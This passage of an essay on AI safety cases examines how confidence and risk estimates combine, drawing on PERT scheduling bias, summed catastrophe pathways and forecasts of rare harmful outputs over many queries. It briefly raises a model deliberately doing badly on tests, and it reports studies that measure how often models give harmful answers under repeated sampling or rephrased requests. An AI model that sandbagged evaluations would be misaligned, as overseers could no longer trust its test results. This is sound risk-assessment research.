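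Dependence can still matter a good deal at high confidence, even though the two rules agree closely. If the seven doubts overlapped completely, so that all the components were true or false together, the overall confidence would be 99.3 per cent instead of 95, and the doubt would be one-seventh as large.

Another weakness of the example is that its three subclaims split the seven-day limit into separate deadlines of one day for detection, five for revision and one for removal. If detection took two days, revision three and removal one, the first subclaim would be false, but the developer would still meet the overall limit. The product estimates the chance of meeting all three deadlines, and the chance of finishing within seven days could be higher. Barrett and colleagues recognise that a quick revision would leave more time for taking the system offline, but neither rule can account for this.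 For a claim about total time, it would make more sense to add up the uncertain durations, as a PERT planner might.

### When claims back each other up

Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed the product and the sum of doubts for Assurance 2.0, but in December 2025 they withdrew both as general rules. They had found that confidence fell at every level of the argument, so the top claim always got a very low figure. The result hardly depended on how the author had arranged the argument. Barrett and colleagues had pointed out a related problem, which is that an author who spells out more assumptions gets a lower score than one who leaves them unstated.

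A low figure can be correct. If twenty independent claims must all be true and each has a 90 per cent chance, the chance that all are true is 12 per cent. The complaint about structure is more persuasive, because subclaims can serve different purposes. An author might include a second test because the first was not convincing enough. The second test should raise confidence in the parent claim, but under the product rule it can only lower it.

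In their new method, Bloomfield and Rushby imagine all the ways the parent claim could be false, which they call concerns, and estimate how much of the concerns' total probability the subclaims eliminate. They still require every subclaim to be true when they check the logic, but how much doubt remains depends on how the subclaims divide up the concerns.

Subclaims may offer separate grounds for believing the same thing. Suppose testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, in which another program examines the code without running it, gives 90 per cent. If the two methods miss faults independently, the doubts multiply:

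doubt in parent = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

Confidence is then 99.5 per cent. Multiplying the doubts is valid only if the methods fail independently, a condition that Bloomfield and Rushby put in a sideclaim. If assessors are only 90 per cent confident in the sideclaim, overall confidence drops to about 90 per cent, which is lower than for testing alone.

At the other extreme, one method may catch nothing that the other misses, and confidence in the parent is then the maximum of the confidences in the two subclaims, here 95 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the maximum as a cautious choice for authors who can't justify independence. In this example it leaves ten times as much doubt as multiplying the doubts would. The gap can also be large when confidence is low. Two subclaims at 49 per cent give 74 per cent under independence, but the true answer could lie anywhere from 49 to 98 per cent.

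When claims share mistakes, assuming independence therefore makes the combined confidence too low if all the claims must be true. It makes the confidence too high if the claims are alternative grounds for one conclusion, because the product of doubts is then too low. The second error is more worrying for AI, where safeguards can fail together and a model that deliberately does badly on one test may do the same on another.

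Subclaims can also cover separate conditions, such as different hazards or different parts of a system. Here Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted average, with weights that add up to one:

confidence in parent = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

The table compares all these rules for the three subclaims at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| Rule | Formula | When it is right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), or 0 if negative | All claims must be true and nothing is known about dependence; gives a lower bound | 0.55 |
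| Product | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | All claims must be true and they are independent | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | c₁ × P(c₂, given c₁) × P(c₃, given both) | All claims must be true and the conditional probabilities are available | 0.761 |
| Weighted average | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | Exactly one of the conditions will occur | 0.86 |
| Maximum | Highest of c₁, c₂, c₃ | Claims are alternative grounds for one conclusion, with complete overlap | 0.90 |
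| Product of doubts | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | Claims are alternative grounds for one conclusion, with independent doubts | 0.997 |

The weighted average uses weights of 0.5 for the claim at 0.90, 0.3 for the one at 0.80 and 0.2 for the one at 0.85. These give 0.86, but Bloomfield and Rushby print 0.865, which is what you would get with the last two weights swapped.

The resulting doubt ranges from 0.3 per cent to 45 per cent, a factor of 150. If all three claims must be true, the combined confidence cannot exceed 0.80, which rules out the average, the maximum and the product of doubts. An assessor who uses one of those rules by mistake will overstate confidence, however good the evidence is.

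### Testing the average

The weighted average is the easiest of these rules to misuse, because safety cases so often divide a claim by hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate it with a system that faces two hazards. Assessors assign 60 per cent of the risk to the first hazard alone, 30 per cent to the second alone and 10 per cent to everything else, including both at once. Their confidence that the system can cope is 90, 95 and 80 per cent respectively. The average is

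(0.6 × 0.90) + (0.3 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.80) = 0.905

This is correct if exactly one of the three conditions will occur and each weight is the probability of that condition. An example is a spacecraft that will land once, in one of three kinds of weather.

A widely used AI system, with millions of users, is likely to meet every condition on the developer's list, many of them within days. It is safe only if it can cope with all three, so all three claims must be true. If the claims are independent, confidence that all three are true is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 68.4 per cent. If nothing is known about their dependence, it could be anywhere from 65 to 80 per cent. The average of 90.5 per cent is above this range, and implies a doubt of 9.5 per cent when the real figure is at least 20.

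An assessor could avoid this by giving nearly all the weight to the condition in which both hazards occur. The average would then equal the confidence that the system can cope with everything, which is what the assessor was trying to calculate.

Averaging confidence across the claims of a safety case is a worse mistake than merge bias, because PERT planners at least judged a project by its worst path. Strong claims raise the average above the confidence in the weakest claim, so a developer could improve the score of a doubtful safety case by adding claims that nobody disputes.

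Bloomfield and Rushby themselves use an average where it doesn't fit. In a case for software correctness, they average 97 per cent for passing the tests, 99 per cent for a correct specification and 92 per cent for a correct "oracle", the standard that decides whether each test result is right, to get 96 per cent. These claims don't describe separate conditions, since an error in the specification can also corrupt the oracle and the tests. They acknowledge this dependence and then model it with a Bayesian network, which they recommend wherever subclaims have complicated links. The network needs more estimates, and they admit that theirs were "plucked from the air". Even so, drawing it makes an assessor think about which errors would spread.

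### Counterexamples and the logical check

Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), had already found similar problems in earlier methods. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they examined twelve proposals and produced implausible results from nine. They adapted the proposers' own examples and kept their choice of weights, so that nobody could easily accuse them of misusing a technique. For two of the other three proposals they had no worked example to adapt, and the example for the third didn't suit the exercise.

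In one of Graydon and Holloway's examples, a system has 21 hazards. Mathematical proofs show that the developers have eliminated 20 of them, and the safety case scores 0.801. If someone entered the wrong premises into the software for one proof, so that it doesn't show what it should, the score falls only to 0.765 and the system still passes. Averaging hides the failure of a single subclaim. With 20 independent subclaims, 19 at 99 per cent and one at 10 per cent, a simple average gives about 95 per cent, although the chance that all 20 are true is about 8 per cent.

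How an author divides the argument can also change the score. Graydon and Holloway merged nineteen of the hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079. The second figure looks like a slip, since the technique's formula gives 0.555, but even that is a large change for a difference in labelling. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a simpler version of the problem. Two subclaims with confidences of 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent. If the author splits the stronger one into ten, each still at 95 per cent, the average rises to 90.9 per cent.

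Bloomfield and Rushby consider the splitting example contrived. They expect a well-made argument to divide naturally, and they note that a tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole campaign. A more direct answer is to divide the original subclaim's weight among its pieces. If the subclaim had half the weight and its ten pieces share that half, the average stays at 72.5 per cent. But even with proper weights, averaging is the wrong rule when all the pieces must be true.

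They reply that, under Assurance 2.0, assessors would never start the calculation for a case with a hidden weak claim. Assessors check the logic first, and they would not accept a subclaim as true if they had very low confidence in it. The parent claim and every claim above it would then lack support until the developer repaired the case. This answers the example of the faulty proof well, provided that somebody notices the fault.

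The logical check works less well for moderate doubts. Suppose a safety case has twenty independent subclaims, each at 95 per cent, and assessors accept all of them as true. The average is 95 per cent, but the chance that all twenty are true is only 36 per cent. Each claim is strong enough to pass the check, so the check doesn't correct the error. Bloomfield and Rushby also don't say how much confidence a claim needs to count as true. When they rework the seven-day example, they calculate with a subclaim at 48 per cent, which many assessors would presumably have rejected earlier.

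Graydon and Holloway also criticise a method that multiplies confidence values. In their example, assessors have at least high confidence that the developers have dealt with each of a system's twenty hazards, yet the method still gives very low confidence in the system. They find this implausible, but whether it is depends on how much the doubts overlap. The low score is misleading if the doubts all come from one shared worry about the quality of the testing. If they are separate, the score may well be right, and the intuition that twenty fairly safe parts make a fairly safe whole wrong.

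In another example, confidence that the hazard list is complete drops from 85 to 0.1 per cent, yet one technique lowers confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5 to 86.4 per cent. An assessor who thinks the list is almost certainly incomplete should not be that confident that the system is safe. Assurance 2.0 handles this better because assessors multiply by their confidence in the sideclaim, here that the list is complete, so the result falls almost to zero.

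### Whether to put a number on confidence at all

Graydon and Holloway argued more broadly that nobody had shown these calculations to be reliable enough for decisions about critical systems. They found only two attempts to test a technique on people. In one, 31 master's students judged short arguments, and their judgements typically differed from the technique's output by about one step on a verbal scale. The students' repeat judgements differed from their own earlier ones by almost as much. The researchers had also used the students' data to set up the technique, which made agreement more likely. In the other study, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed after a presentation that a technique would make assessments more accurate, but they had not compared its results with what happened to real systems.

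The inputs are also a problem, because assessors have to rely on judgement. Engineers have failure records for many mechanical components, but there is no comparable record of how often a given kind of evidence supports a given kind of claim. Barrett and colleagues suggested having language models act as a panel of experts who give estimates and revise them in rounds, because others could then repeat the exercise and inspect the reasoning. Repeatability is useful, but Graydon and Holloway observe that a technique that always reported "medium" confidence would also be perfectly repeatable, so repeatability does not show that the estimates are accurate.

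Even a good estimate may not be enough to reach a decision if nobody has decided how much confidence is required. Few of the proposals that Graydon and Holloway reviewed came with a clear rule for turning the result into a decision. Without such a rule, a reader who sees "80 per cent" can't tell whether the system has passed or by how much.

Bloomfield and Rushby give historical examples for both sides. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, although engineers were seriously worried about how its seals would behave in the cold.

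Bloomfield and Rushby now recommend numbers as a supplement to the logical check and the search for objections. They want to use the numbers to compare arguments, find out which claims matter most, and decide where a less dangerous system could manage with cheaper evidence. These uses don't require the final figure to be accurate, so they offer little support for using it to approve a system that could cause a catastrophe. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby had earlier advised assessors to use such calculations mainly for less critical systems.

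A confidence estimate can be more useful for rejecting a safety case than for approving one. If a case requires a claim to be true and assessors have only 80 per cent confidence in it, their confidence in the whole case can't exceed 80 per cent. This limit follows from one estimate, without assuming that the claims are independent. Approval is harder because assessors need to know that no claim is weak and that the doubts about all the claims don't add up to too much.

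A single percentage also doesn't distinguish between a lack of evidence and conflicting evidence. An assessor might assign 50 per cent to a claim that nobody has tested, and to another for which 49 results are favourable and 49 unfavourable. *Subjective logic*, a form of probability that keeps uncertainty separate from disbelief, can tell them apart. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* uses it to divide an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With r favourable results, s unfavourable results and the usual starting weight of 2, the uncertainty is

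u = 2/(r + s + 2)

The untested claim has an uncertainty of 1, and the claim with balanced evidence has an uncertainty of 0.02. Authors must also state how each group of subclaims supports its parent claim. The method has separate rules for evidence from independent sources and for evidence that overlaps, so the results depend on somebody's judgement of which sources are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby think that such methods work better for weighing evidence than for assessing the argument built on it, which they prefer to judge by logic.

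Few AI developers have had to choose between these rules so far. Feakins and colleagues found that the "vast majority" of safety-case analyses in the AI alignment field are qualitative. The problem remains without numbers, since a reader who is fairly confident in each of twenty claims can easily become fairly confident in the whole case.

A company that builds on someone else's model has even less information for its safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) apply Assurance 2.0 to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They note that such companies would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, which they could build into their own, but that AI developers don't currently provide one.

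Developers can also state a probability of harm in the top claim, as Bloomfield and Rushby say is done for some nuclear systems. They must then support the figure by combining probabilities of harm, and still allow for the possibility that the argument is mistaken.

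## Adding up risk across parallel pathways

A system causes a catastrophe if any one of its pathways leads to one. Assessors who have a yearly probability for each pathway therefore need the probability that at least one pathway leads to catastrophe that year. This can be several times higher than the highest single figure and can't be lower, so using the highest figure as the total can understate the risk. PERT planners made the corresponding mistake with dates when they estimated a project's finish from only the path with the longest expected duration, and mathematicians were working out the size of that error by the early 1960s.

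### Why merging paths finish late

Ballesteros-Pérez explains merge bias with dice. Suppose two crews start work on the same day, and each takes as many weeks as the roll of a die. A third crew can't begin until both have finished. Each of the first two takes 3.5 weeks on average, but the third has to wait for the higher roll, which averages about 4.5. If it had to wait for ten crews, there would be an 84 per cent chance that at least one rolled a six, and the average wait would be 5.8 weeks.

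The general proof is short. Let X₁ to Xₙ be the durations of n paths that merge. However the project turns out, the longest path takes at least as long as any particular path, so its average is at least as high as the average of any particular path:

E[max(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≥ max(E[X₁], …, E[Xₙ])

Here E means the average over all possible outcomes. The left side is the project's average duration, and the right side is the duration PERT planners calculate. The two are equal only if one path is always the longest. Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, call the difference the "Jensen gap" because the result is a special case of Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages. The result holds whether or not the durations are independent and whatever the shape of their distributions, so better estimates for the separate tasks can't remove the error.

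The size of the error does depend on those things. If the paths are independent and follow identical normal distributions, the average finish is later than PERT's date by 0.56 standard deviations for two paths, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten, according to a standard table, *Expected values of normal order statistics*. The delay grows more slowly as more paths are added, reaching only 2.15 standard deviations for 39. In the Navy's example project, the finish date had a standard deviation of 6.2 weeks. Five such paths in parallel would finish, on average, about seven weeks later than PERT's estimate.

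The bias is smaller when paths tend to run late together. Each path's delay can be split into a part that all the paths share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every path by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how far the longest path is ahead of the others. Only the separate parts do, and if every pair of paths has correlation ρ, their standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole delay. For n equal paths with standard deviation σ,

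average excess = eₙ × σ × √(1 − ρ)

where eₙ is the figure from the table. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the seven weeks to five, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts them to just over two.

### The bias in real schedules

Hulett (2000), in *Project schedule risk analysis*, measured the error in a small project. A chain of five tasks takes 17 days on the ordinary critical-path calculation and an average of 21 days under PERT, which allows for possible delays to each task. When Hulett simulated three identical chains in parallel 5,000 times, the project took 24 days on average. PERT accounted for the four days added by uncertainty in the tasks, but not the three added by merging. The normal formula gives almost the same answer. Hulett's figures imply a standard deviation of about 3.5 days for one chain, and the excess for three equal paths is 0.85 standard deviations, or about three days.

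Running paths in parallel reduces the chance of finishing on time more than it delays the average finish. Each of Hulett's three chains had about a 45 per cent chance of finishing by day 21, so the chance that all three would was 0.45³, or about 9 per cent. In the GAO example, two lines of testing each had a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time, which gave the milestone a 36 per cent chance. A third line, also at 60 per cent, would have reduced that to 22 per cent.

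In *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network*, Klingel (1966) found a very large bias in PERT's calculations for an actual project. The project's manager would have been "grossly misled" into believing that the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. Klingel attributed the bias to a combination of several parallel paths, similar average durations and large variances.

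By then planners had partial remedies. Clark, who had helped to develop PERT, published formulas for the average and spread of the later of two finish times, even when the two times are correlated (Clark, 1961, *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*). With more than two paths, a planner treats the later of the first two finish times as another normal distribution, compares it with the third path, and so on. Fulkerson (1962), in *Expected Critical Path Lengths in PERT Networks*, worked forward through the network instead, averaging the latest arrival at each event over all possible durations of the tasks leading directly into it. Only that average is carried to the next event, so the final date is still too early, but it is never worse than PERT's and usually much better.

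Trietsch and Baker consider the problem solved because planners can now run a Monte Carlo simulation of the whole network. But this only helps planners who run one, and *PERT Completion Times Revisited* criticises introductory courses for mentioning the bias and then moving quickly to the standard approximations.

### Five pathways to harm

The same inequality applies to catastrophes. We can score each pathway 1 in a year when it leads to a catastrophe and 0 in any other year, so its average score is its yearly probability of catastrophe. The highest score in a year is 1 if at least one pathway leads to a catastrophe, so the average of the highest score is the overall yearly probability of catastrophe, which the assessor needs. By the argument about schedules, this is at least as large as the highest probability for any single pathway.

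There is an upper limit too. Adding up the probabilities counts a year with two catastrophes twice, so the sum can be too high but never too low:

highest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

These are Fréchet bounds like those for safety claims, but for events joined by "or" instead of "and". If the pathways are independent, the exact answer is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

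Suppose a system has five pathways to catastrophe, each with a probability of 0.2 per cent a year, and the developer tolerates a total risk of 0.5 per cent a year. An assessor who judges the system by its worst pathway would pass the system easily. If the pathways are independent, however, the total risk is 1 − 0.998⁵, or 1.0 per cent a year, which is twice the tolerance.

If harm on one pathway makes harm on the others more likely, the total is between 0.2 and 1.0 per cent. It is 0.2 per cent only if all five pathways always lead to harm in the same years. Using only the highest pathway figure is dangerous because it leaves out the other four pathways and can understate the total by up to a factor of five, or a factor of n with n pathways. Assuming independence is fairly safe here, because it gives almost the highest total possible.

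An assessor might argue that the pathways overlap enough to bring the total back within the tolerance. How much overlap that would take follows from an exact relation:

P(at least one) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / k

where k is the average number of pathways that lead to harm in a year when at least one does. The probabilities add up to 1.0 per cent, so the total falls to 0.5 per cent only if k is two. The assessor would have to explain why catastrophes should come in pairs, perhaps because one flaw in a safeguard could open several pathways. Overlap also doesn't reduce the expected number of catastrophes, which stays at one per hundred years. They just fall in fewer and worse years.

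As with verbal grades, assessors can combine the five probabilities only if they refer to comparable events. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists economic damage, physical harm, loss of trust and violations of rights among the risks that an overall judgement must cover. Assessors can avoid part of the difficulty of comparing these harms by setting one level of harm, such as a number of deaths, and estimating how likely each pathway is to exceed it.

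### When one pathway dominates

One objection is that one pathway is usually much more likely than the rest, so its probability is close enough to the total. In schedules, similar reasoning often justifies ignoring all but the longest chain. The Navy's planner dropped a chain due in week 58 because another was due in week 85. Even if each chain had a standard deviation of six weeks, the resulting bias would be less than an hour by Clark's formula.

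The bias shrinks more slowly for probabilities than for schedules as the gap between the largest component and the others grows. In a schedule, a path expected to finish far ahead of the longest one has almost no effect on the finish date, but a pathway to harm that is a tenth as likely as the worst one can still add as much as a tenth of the worst one's probability to the total. The table shows four versions of the five-pathway system, all with the same probability for the most likely pathway.

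| Yearly probabilities of the pathways | Highest | Sum | Largest possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 5 times |
| 0.2%, 0.1%, 0.05%, 0.025% and 0.025% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2 times |
| One at 0.2% and four at 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.28% | 1.4 times |
| One at 0.2% and four at 0.002% | 0.2% | 0.208% | 1.04 times |

Only the first version exceeds the tolerance of 0.5 per cent. If all the smaller pathways together come to less than a tenth of the largest, the bias is below 10 per cent, which hardly matters when any of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten. A small bias could still change the result when the risk is close to the tolerance. One pathway at 0.45 per cent is within the tolerance on its own, but adding four others at 0.02 per cent each brings the total to 0.53 per cent.

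The number of small pathways matters as well as their size. A hundred pathways, each a fiftieth as likely as the worst one, together add twice as much risk as the worst one does.

Even if one pathway dominates now, it may not stay dominant. A developer who wants to reduce risk will normally work on the worst pathway until it is no worse than the next. Separate limits for each domain encourage the same pattern, because a company has little reason to keep spending on a domain that already meets its limit. Both pressures would bring the remaining risks closer together, and merge bias is largest when they are equal. This is a guess about incentives, and it will be hard to test while developers grade their risks in words rather than numbers.

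### Setting a limit for the total

The simplest correction is to compare the sum of the probabilities with the tolerance. The sum can't understate the total for the listed pathways, and using it doesn't require knowing how they depend on one another. A developer can also apply this method in advance by dividing up the tolerance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) suggests treating the tolerance as a budget and giving each capability a share. A company that wanted to concentrate on coding might allot more to cyberattacks and less to everything else. An equal split of the 0.5 per cent in the example would allow each pathway 0.1 per cent, and all five would exceed that.

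Dividing the tolerance by the number of pathways amounts to a safety margin of five. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers often omit safety margins, even though regulatory documents call for them.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, used to allow 30 expected public casualties per million launches from each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and distant blast effects. *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these separate limits with a single limit of 100 per million for all three together. Expected casualties are convenient for setting a combined limit because they add up exactly, whether or not the hazards are independent.

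The new rule allows more total risk than the old one. The old limits allowed a total of 90 per million, and because the FAA now states the limit to one significant figure, a launch with up to 149 per million can pass without a waiver. The FAA was following the US Air Force, which had conducted more than 5,000 launches under the old limit before deciding that it could safely relax it. AI developers have no comparable record. The combined limit did correct the treatment of lopsided risks. A launch with 80 per million from debris and almost nothing from the other hazards would have failed under the old rule, even though its total was below the 90 per million that the rule allowed across all hazards.

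Dividing a risk budget can also leave gaps. The FAA gave launch and reentry separate allowances, and the company ACTA objected that neither covered a spacecraft that broke down in orbit and later fell to Earth by itself. The FAA agreed that it doesn't regulate this risk, saying the law lets it license only deliberate reentries. A developer that divided its risk tolerance among cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control would have a similar problem with any harm that didn't clearly belong to one of those categories.

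The current regulation, *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, still applies the limit to each launch separately. The total risk over a year therefore grows with the number of launches, even if each one meets the limit. This problem is much larger for AI systems, because people use them billions of times a day.

### Many queries to one model

Each query to a model is another chance of a harmful answer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of queries times the probability of failure per query. If a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give one harmful answer a day on average. The chance of at least one on any given day is 63 per cent, since some days will have none and others several.

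Judging the total risk by the riskiest query greatly underestimates it when there are many queries. Suppose a model receives 10,000 queries, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer. The riskiest query has a 0.01 per cent chance of producing one, but the chance of at least one harmful answer is again 63 per cent, more than 6,000 times as high. Independence is also a more reasonable assumption for queries than for pathways, because the model normally generates each answer by a fresh random draw.

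Developers can't test a model on as many queries as it will receive after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast the results of a large deployment from a small test. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it will show a particular bad behaviour. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, the elicitation probability is 0.1 per cent, but a single trial would probably make the query look harmless. The product formula for independent pathways then combines these probabilities into the chance of at least one bad answer across all the queries.

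The most dangerous query in a deployment of 100,000 is unlikely to turn up in a test of 1,000, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the most dangerous ones that did:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each one into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. For many distributions, these points lie close to a straight line.
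4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to predict the highest score among n queries, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line is typical of the Gumbel distribution. The largest of several draws from a Gumbel distribution also follows a Gumbel distribution, much as the sum of several normal draws is also normal, so it suits problems about maxima.

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models of the time and their base versions. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. This rose to 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to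 forecast the worst of 90,000.

The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very bad. Encouragingly, the method underestimated 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer, made from 1,000 queries, were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average. That chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

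In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword specific to each substance. The average error for the worst query fell to a factor of about 1.5. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly forecast whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

These results come from old models and from extrapolations of at most a thousandfold. The test queries also came from the same source as the queries used to represent real use. Attackers who learn which requests work will change what they ask, so a forecast based on past queries could be much too low.

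Measuring an elicitation probability well by brute force takes tens of thousands of samples when the behaviour appears once in 10,000 answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used 10 to 20 times fewer. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled answers from the altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates how often the original model would misbehave. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it relies on another AI model to recognise harmful answers.

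Angell and colleagues also showed that judging a model by a single answer to each request can be misleading. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any tricks to get round the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when asked once, and to 74 per cent at least once in 10,000 attempts. For Phi-4, the figures were 1 and 27 per cent. The risk also depended on wording. With Qwen2.5-7B, one request for ways to spread xenophobia had a 0.02 per cent chance of drawing a harmful answer, while a paraphrase had a 45 per cent chance.

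A harmful answer leads to catastrophe only if somebody acts on it and succeeds, so these probabilities cover one step of a pathway. An assessor who estimates that step by asking each question once may put its probability far too low, and the error carries through to the pathway's total.

### Successive releases and rival developers

Risk can also build up from one release to the next. Developers often assess marginal risk, meaning the risk that a new model adds to what already exists. Suppose a company accepts any release that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each new model adds 0.1. Ten releases would all pass, but together they would raise the yearly chance by one percentage point, twice the tolerance in the five-pathway example.

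The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to boiling a frog, and recommends setting a stable threshold for tolerable risk before assessing marginal risk. The choice of baseline matters just as much. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with the world before modern AI from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently say which they use. With a tolerance of 0.5 per cent, the sixth release in the example would fail if risk were measured from before modern AI, but no release would ever fail if risk were measured from the latest models.

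Simple addition can overstate the danger from successive releases. If a company withdraws each model when it launches the next, most of the old model's risk ends, unless anyone can download its weights. The *International AI Safety Report* also points out that society can strengthen its defences as models improve, which would keep marginal risk down.

Risk also adds up across developers. Five companies that each keep within a tolerance of 0.5 per cent could together pose a risk of 2.5 per cent a year. If each company checked only its worst pathway, as in the example, the combined risk from 25 pathways at 0.2 per cent each would be 4.9 per cent, almost 25 times the figure any one company had checked.

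How much the companies' risks add up depends on the type of harm. An attacker who can get the same help from any of five models may need only one of them, so the five risks of misuse overlap. By contrast, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, observes that accidental harms such as bad health advice tend to grow with the number of users. A company that weakens its safeguards because a rival has done so is therefore likely to increase the total harm from accidents. GovAI also warns that one company's decision could lead many others to weaken their safeguards at the same time.

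People disagree about how much of the total risk to attribute to one company. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter disputed this with an example in which three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If those chances are independent, the total is 99.2 per cent, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96 per cent. The commenter is right about risks that large. At 0.5 per cent each, the total is about 1.5 per cent and removing one developer cuts it by about a third, as the post assumed. So when risks are near the tolerance in the example, a company can't use its rivals' risks to excuse its own. Keeping the total within a limit would still require someone with access to every company's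 estimates, most plausibly a regulator, to divide the risk budget among the companies.

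## Describing the uncertainty in each estimate

Each of the five pathways in the earlier example had a probability of exactly 0.2 per cent a year, but no assessor could know that figure so precisely. A more realistic estimate is that the true probability is as likely to be above 0.2 per cent as below it, with a 5 per cent chance that it is above 2 per cent. To include this uncertainty in the total, the assessor has to describe it with a distribution. Schedulers and AI risk modellers both tend to choose some form of beta distribution, which has a fixed upper limit. The limit has little effect on a project's average finish date, but it can greatly change the estimated chance of an extreme catastrophe.

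### What a PERT distribution assumes

A PERT distribution is a beta distribution that an assessor sets with a minimum (a), a most likely value (m) and a maximum (b). At any value x between a and b, the height of the curve is proportional to

(x − a)ʳ × (b − x)ˢ

where r = 4(m − a)/(b − a) and s = 4(b − m)/(b − a)

The first factor falls to zero at the minimum and the second at the maximum. The exponents r and s always add up to 4, which is the 4 in the PERT formula for the mean. Their sum controls how tightly the curve clusters around its peak. *Advanced Scheduling Techniques*, a textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, gives the mean as (a + km + b)/(k + 2) when the exponents add up to k. A smaller k would flatten the curve and move the mean towards the middle of the range.

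An engineer who supplies a, m and b hasn't said how likely values near the maximum are. The 4 determines that, and the Navy team had no data to support it. With a minimum of 0, a peak at 0.2 and a maximum of 2, the curve gives the top quarter of the range a probability of only about 1 in 300, and values above 2 a probability of zero.

### The size and direction of the errors

*An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, by MacCrimmon and Ryavec, examines three possible sources of error in the figures for a single task: the beta distribution, the formulas for the mean and standard deviation, and mistakes in the engineers' three estimates. According to Sullivan and Hayya (1978), in *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis*, the study found that the mean could be wrong by up to 33 per cent and the standard deviation by up to 17 per cent. MacCrimmon and Ryavec expected errors below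 5 or 10 per cent in realistic cases.

The extreme figures are fractions of the range from a to b. Suppose the most likely value is the minimum, but the true curve is almost flat. The true mean is then about halfway up the range, while the formula puts it one-sixth of the way up, which is too low by a third of the range. If the true values instead cluster tightly at the minimum, the formula puts the mean too high by a sixth of the range. The PERT standard deviation is always a sixth of the range, or 17 per cent, even when the true values hardly vary. The formulas can therefore err in either direction, depending on the shape of the curve, which the engineer was not asked about.

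Ellwein (1966), in *A Study and Analysis of the Stochastic Model and Assumptions*, checked the mean formula against beta curves that had a standard deviation of one-sixth of the range. The formula was typically wrong by about 1 per cent of the range. It was slightly too high when the peak was a quarter or a third of the way up the range, and 1.3 per cent too low when the peak was only a twelfth of the way up. Estimates of catastrophic harm often look like this last case, with the most likely value near the bottom and a long tail above it, but an error of this size hardly matters.

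Mistakes in the inputs were more serious. Like MacCrimmon and Ryavec, Ellwein assumed that an engineer's estimate of the most likely time could be wrong by 10 per cent either way, and that the estimate of the pessimistic time could be anywhere from 10 per cent too low to 20 per cent too high. For a task whose longest time was three times its shortest, these mistakes could make the mean wrong by 9 to 16 per cent of the range, or by about 2 per cent if they largely cancelled out.

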